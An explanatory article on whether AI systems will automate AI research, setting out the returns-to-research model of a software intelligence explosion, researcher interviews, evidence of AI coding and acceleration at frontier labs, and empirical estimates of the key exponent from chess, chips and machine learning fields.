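# Will AI automate AI research, and how fast would software progress then compound?

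## What would happen if AI did AI research?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build and run. If AI systems took over this work, every improvement they made would also improve the workforce developing the next one. Researchers disagree about whether progress would then keep accelerating or surge for a while and gradually slow down.

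Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI and forecasts its effects. According to its *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models.

The debate has two main questions. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) asks the first, "Can AI do AI R&D?" The second assumes that it can. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) imagines a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers, and asks, "If they all worked on advancing AI, how much would AI progress accelerate?"

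### The feedback loop

The idea is much older than any data on it. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* credits its best-known form to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1966 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

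Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Even if each machine can design a better successor, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to work out, in which case progress could continue indefinitely without anything like an explosion. His argument needs a comparison between how fast the designers improve and how fast the design problem gets harder. Recent models are attempts to provide one.

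*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into two steps. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because they do more of the work, do it faster, or cost less to run and so can run in greater numbers. The larger workforce then produces still better AI systems. Chips could enter the loop too, since AI can help design them, but new hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install, whereas a developer can use improved software for further research almost at once. Much of the debate therefore holds the stock of chips fixed and considers software alone. Accelerating progress under that restriction is usually called a *software intelligence explosion*. Epoch AI's 2024 work calls it a "software singularity", a term it takes from the researcher Tom Davidson.

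### What the model measures

*Software progress* means better algorithms, data and training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures it by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If new methods halve the computing power needed, software efficiency has doubled.

*Research effort* is the amount of research labour being done by people or machines. The *returns to research effort*, written r, describe how software efficiency grows as that effort accumulates. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1, quadruples if r = 2, and rises by only 41% if r = 0.5.

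The equation behind r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the version for automated research:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth rate is proportional, as in "40% a year".

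The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β = 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71% of its previous value. Researchers have already made some of the easy gains, which can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

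The exponent λ measures how much the field gains from more effort at the same moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ = 0.6, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' nicknames "fishing out" for β and "stepping on toes" for λ.

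The returns to research effort are the ratio r = λ/β, which determines how much effort must grow to keep progress at a steady pace. When A doubles, the term A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β. To cancel this, E^λ must grow by the same factor, so effort must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r). At r = 2, a field needs 41% more researchers after each doubling of efficiency to maintain its pace. At r = 1 it needs twice as many, and at r = 0.5 four times as many. Human research fields also need growing effort, which is why, in Jones's account, long-run growth in technology depends on a growing population.

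### Closing the loop

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort available would be E = cA in Epoch AI's model, where c is the stock of computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If better software then halved the computation needed for each token, the same chips could do the work of 40 million.

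Substituting cA for E takes three lines:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ

= θ · c^λ · A^λ · A^(−β)

= (θ · c^λ) · A^(λ−β)

The bracket contains only constants, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ > β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves; if λ < β, growth slows down. Since β is positive, λ > β is the same condition as r > 1.

The steady-pace calculation gives the same threshold, r = 1. Under full automation, research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because keeping a steady pace takes less than twice the effort, and slows when r is below 1, because it takes more. Epoch AI calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At exactly r = 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

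The step E = cA fits best if A measures the computation needed to *run* an AI researcher, since halving that computation doubles the number of researchers. More efficient *training* gives a developer a more capable system from the same chips, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation then works only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those capability gains, which they call a questionable assumption. The number could rise by more or less than that. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably do little for the world, and Chan and colleagues note that a crowd of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord concludes that the model describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also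 work on becoming more intelligent.

The equation also leaves out any input besides researchers, such as the computing power used in experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same threshold and calls the model "highly simplistic". The model remains the common reference point because it reduces a vague argument to a quantity, r, that people can try to estimate. Published estimates of r for AI software are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

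### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. All the times below scale with this assumption, so they would halve if the first doubling took six months. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.71. The second doubling takes about 8.5 months, the third takes 6, and the fourth a little over 4. The total time for all the doublings is a geometric series, 12 × (1 + 0.71 + 0.71² + …) = 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings happen within that period. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the curve rises without limit as it approaches a finite date, whereas an exponential curve keeps the same doubling time forever.

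The table adds three other cases.

| λ | β | r | Effort needed to hold the pace after each doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 41 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.93 | 7.5 years | about 15 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 times | 1 | 10 years | no finite limit |
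| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 2.30 times | 1.09 | 15 years | no finite limit |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress still accelerates, but slowly. The tenth doubling takes more than six months, and the infinite series of doubling times sums to about 15 years. Few people would call the early years an explosion. If β is 0.72 instead, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the last.

So r decides *whether* progress accelerates, while the difference λ − β decides *how fast* the acceleration builds. The two can come apart. Halve both exponents in the second row, to 0.3 and 0.25, and r is still 1.2, yet λ − β drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the time to convergence roughly doubles, to 29 years. An estimate of r alone, however precise, would not tell anyone how much warning to expect. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point, but its distance from 1 measures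 speed.)

### Below the threshold, and near infinity

"Fizzle" is a misleading word for the last row of the table, because efficiency there still grows a thousandfold in 15 years and never stops growing. Ho and Whitfill point out that AIs improve AIs whatever the value of r, and that the threshold determines only whether the improvements come fast enough to feed on themselves.

Automation could still speed up progress a lot when it arrives, even if r is below 1. The threshold describes the long run, after AI has taken over the research. The takeover itself could raise effort from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions, which would immediately raise the growth rate in the equation. At λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in effort multiplies the growth rate by about 63. With β = 0.72, growth would then slow, but efficiency would have to double about fifty times before growth fell back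 to its earlier rate. These figures illustrate that a large speed-up is possible with r below 1, but they are unreliable as predictions. As Ho and Whitfill warn, Jones designed the equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed it under a shock of this size. The model also begins at full automation, while Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) allows that an intelligence explosion, on some definitions, could begin well before that point.

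The infinite limit above the threshold is a feature of the model, not a forecast. In the fastest case in the table, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes about 12 hours. Yet Chan and colleagues note that a single training run for a leading system can take three months or more. They add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, hardware can operate only so fast, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and shows that the vertical line requires the time per trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. If each trip has a fixed minimum length, efficiency can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite in finite time.

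How much this matters depends on when growth slows. Thorstad, a sceptic, cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed long before then, and current projections level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad therefore argues that early accelerating growth proves little, and that believers in an explosion must show that the acceleration would continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

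Ord accepts that such curves break down, but replies that a model can be useful over a limited range. If software efficiency hit a hard ceiling after a thousandfold gain, the case with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 would still come close to that ceiling in a little over three years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a similar middle position between dismissing the feedback loop and expecting extremely rapid gains to continue. It forecasts a significant extra acceleration around the time AI systems overtake the best human scientists and engineers.

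## How much of AI research can AI do?

The model of the feedback loop begins once AI does all the research. To judge how near that point is, we need to know what AI researchers do and which parts of their work AI already does. Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs open-ended questions for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Epoch AI published the interviews in August 2024, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but their predictions were specific enough to check two years later.

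### What researchers expected

Owen's interviewees described research as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and studying the results. Deciding what to try mattered a great deal but took fairly little time. Writing and debugging code took much more, and even senior researchers still did a lot of it. In *Automation of AI R&D*, the full report on the interviews, Owen (2024) sorts the steps by how easily AI could take them over. Writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than setting research directions and interpreting results.

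Of eight researchers asked about the next five years, two expected agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to implement whole experiments from a plain-language description. That could automate at least half of their work, judging by how they said they spent their time. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight thought engineering would drive automation, and they disagreed mainly about when.

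Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests then under development. In one, an AI system had to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each fragment of a text to the others, with a "sparse" version that saves computation by skipping many of the comparisons. It then had to train the model a little further and measure its performance. In the other, it had to stop simultaneous operations from interfering with one another in a program written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips.

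Six of the eight said that AI able to solve such tasks would automate a significant part of AI R&D. One of them, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, put the saving at 60% of working time. A dissenter thought automating the same task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". This researcher also objected that bugs that trigger an error message are much easier to fix than bugs that produce wrong results without any error, and that help with the harder bugs would be far more useful. Most of the eight doubted that AI would soon reach even the level of the sample tasks.

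They named five obstacles:

- **Reliability.** If an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.
- **Open-ended planning.** An agent might have to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% with no instructions on how.
- **Long context.** A model may accept millions of tokens of code without being able to make good use of them.
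- **Deep reasoning.** One researcher found GPT-4, then a leading model, too shallow to design good code for AI chips.
- **Novelty.** Some training methods work only at very large scale, so neither small experiments nor past examples are much of a guide.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers a year later, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path as Owen's interviewees, from coding to AI research. But discussion had shifted to what would follow, and almost all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research. Twenty of the 25 ranked that automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of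 the newest systems but also have more incentive to believe in them. The sample leaned towards people already interested in the subject, since only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part and the interviewers found seven of them by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion".

### Engineering since 2024

The two optimists of 2024 have come closest in their forecasts for engineering, where progress is well ahead of their five-year schedule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share above 80% by May 2026, and the company's October 2026 securities filing puts it above 90% for September.

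Agents also run well-specified experiments of the kind Owen asked about. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Anthropic's best model averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude has also debugged training failures. After a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, it traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

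Several of the five obstacles have shrunk as well. Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged success. On long context, Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck, who uses Codex, the company's coding agent, in unfamiliar parts of the codebase. He says Codex reads colleagues' internal discussions, collects useful changes from their unfinished experiments, chooses settings and assembles the new experiment. This is one enthusiastic user's account, and The Next Web points out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the company's broader figures on agent use. Those figures also don't show whether the work improved or took less time overall.

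The amount of code written is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considers a case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise would then have to include a lot of code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. Some of that code may still be valuable. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

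In July 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of volume. It took the accepted changes from 41 core contributors to the public code for Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

| Quarter | Working days in the sample | Days with 12 or more hours of estimated effort | Days with 24 or more |
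|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could do 24 hours' work in a day unaided, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. The headline rise from 2% to 8% starts from only two days out of 101, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 is better evidence. The hours are rough, since the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

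### Judgement and novelty

Progress is less clear on the work Owen's interviewees thought hardest to automate. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

Its most ambitious test gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, which is more than most of the 2024 interviewees expected by now. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

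Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. The increase is more informative than either percentage, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

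Tests by outsiders are less encouraging. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The contrast probably comes from how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success automatically, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and people may still disagree afterwards.

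Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if its judgement is weak. It says that breakthrough ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions while agents did the rest. This argument is plausible for a speed-up with people still involved, but it gives less support to the model of full automation, in which people no longer choose the directions.

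### From automated tasks to faster research

A list of everything researchers do would show which parts AI has not yet taken over. Economists who study automation use O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries are far too broad for this. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

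Epoch AI therefore drafted a list for AI R&D alone in June 2026, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, and at 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly leads. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and warns that the list could be a poor guide if future AI systems do research in ways that look nothing like human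 work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans may still have supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias they have towards work like their own would affect it, though bias alone would be hard pressed to explain such a steep rise in six months.

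The share of tasks or work that AI does is not enough to calculate how much it speeds up research. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The limit would be 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so the last few tasks make a large difference. The true gain could be more than 1.35 because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or less because supervision takes time and some tasks hold up all the others. An unweighted count of tasks is an even worse guide, because choosing a research direction would count the same as tidying up a chart.

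Making researchers faster doesn't speed up the whole field in proportion, partly because experiments also need computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a gain roughly ten times what it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this estimate and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already mean a large acceleration. The poll can't show whether the gain was real. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions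 and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated when answering such surveys.

### Has progress sped up so far?

The more direct approach is to look at how fast AI systems improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
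- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. The first three measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

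Automated research is a poor explanation for that change, because reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Several continuously accelerating curves also fitted the data well, so the study doesn't show whether progress shifted once to a faster trend or keeps accelerating, as the feedback model predicts for r above 1. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

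The strongest evidence of a later, AI-driven acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

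The doubling rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Across all developers' models, the figure was only 1.4. The gap might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

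Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the public version of its August report, it had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version called it plausible that the company had already exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Given this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the policy sets its threshold at 2.

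## Does research output outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas?

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only while r, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1. Nobody can observe r under those conditions yet, so researchers have estimated it from fields with records of both human research effort and its results.

### The economy and the chip industry

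*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

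Even when ideas get harder to find, r can still be above 1. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled a little more than four times, which suggests an r of about 5. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give figures of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though they suspect these are somewhat too high.

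Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by 25%, and doubling productivity takes almost nine times the effort.

Erdil and colleagues rechecked this figure. The simplest method applies when effort and results both grow at steady rates. Rising effort then exactly offsets rising difficulty, and r is simply the ratio of the two growth rates:

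r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. A fuller statistical fit gave 0.25.

Productivity and research effort rose so nearly in step that 67 years of data give about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The low r for the economy therefore depends on the assumption that research drives productivity, which is reasonable, but these data barely support it. The economy-wide figure is also a poor guide to any one technology, including AI software, since r for chips is more than ten times as high.

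### Chess

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured results by Stockfish's gains in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, and converted those gains into equivalent computing power, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling.

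This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the equation that allows for random jumps. They found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts r only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

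Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would have put r at about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This shortcut can be badly wrong when growth is unsteady, but researchers often lack the data to use any other method.

Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has frequent measurements of both effort and results, which made it possible to test the model as well as fit it. Epoch AI could reject the hypothesis that testing had no effect (p = 0.004), and a model that included testing predicted the last fifth of the measurements slightly better than one without it. But developers may run more tests when they expect easy gains, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing would come from gains being easier at those times. The input is also experiments rather than researchers, so the result may not apply to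 a sudden increase in researchers.

Chess is the best-measured field, but Eth and Davidson consider it less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition, for which the data are much poorer.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a standard method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true). For each field, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work.

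One growth rate can't determine λ, β and the overall pace of research. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide spread of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the observation. A single observation considerably narrowed their starting distribution for r, which had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
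|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians exceed 1, but Epoch AI says the finding is not statistically significant. The interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but their growth rate is a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another group's conclusion that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

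With one observation per field, nobody can check whether the equation fits. The results also depend on the starting distribution, especially its assumption about the initial pace of progress. The relevant efficiency measure for the feedback loop is the cost of running an AI researcher, but the figures for the two fields closest to modern AI measure other things. The computer vision figure measures the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn a task.

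### Language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models in November 2025, using papers on natural language processing to measure effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues report a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, while the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1. The results are therefore most favourable to an explosion for language models, the field that matters most.

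Chan and colleagues used the averages across the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. If the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. This result depends on each exponent as well as on their ratio, r, and the exponents are much less certain than the ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

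Ho and Whitfill also tried to avoid counting papers. They measured effort directly, from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025, and divided growth in software efficiency by a weighted average of growth in the two inputs:

r = software growth / (compute weight × compute growth + staff weight × staff growth)

= 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85)

= 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

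These are continuous growth rates, so 1.1 corresponds to tripling each year, 1.3 to growing 3.7-fold and 0.85 to growing 2.3-fold. The weights come from OpenAI's budget. If a company spends its research money well, an extra dollar helps research equally whether it goes to computing or salaries, and each input's share of spending then measures its contribution to research. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so the compute share was 59%. A broader accounting gives 75%, and Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two.

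Raising the weight from 59% to 75% would lower r only from 0.99 to 0.93. Growth in software efficiency matters far more, because r is proportional to it. The calculation also divides one growth rate by another, the shortcut that gave nearly three times the fitted value for chess.

### How fast is software improving?

The growth rate of 1.1 reflects a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. That estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

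Other measures give lower figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's formula to several rates, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Resulting r |
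|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's interval | 0.6 |
| 2.5× | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 0.8 |
| 3× | Earlier estimate for pre-training | 0.96 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's interval | 3.4 |

These results are illustrations, not new estimates of r. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently with the growth of post-training, the later stages that include training models to reason. If so, the formula's assumption of steady growth is wrong. But the table does show why it is hard to tell whether r is above 1. In this formula, r passes 1 when software improves by about 3.2× a year, a rate that the evidence can hardly distinguish from 3×.

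The same uncertainty affects estimates of how strong the feedback loop already is. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that, with people still doing much of the research, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Their threshold corresponds to an r of roughly 1. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 7.5%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

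Most estimates of software progress come from comparing released models, which requires knowing how much computing power was used to train each one and how capable it is. Developers often keep the amount of computing power secret, and models soon reach the top of the benchmarks used to measure capability. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and track how much computing power models need to reach it, but there are usually only a few models at each level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a yearly improvement of 5 to the power 12, or more than 200 million times.

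Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho's own 2024 model assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that labs differ. For example, if a lab with good methods releases its model later than a lab with poor ones, Ho's model may count the difference between them as progress over time. Differences between labs could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

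Some apparent progress may also come from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if one leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Developers can also tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

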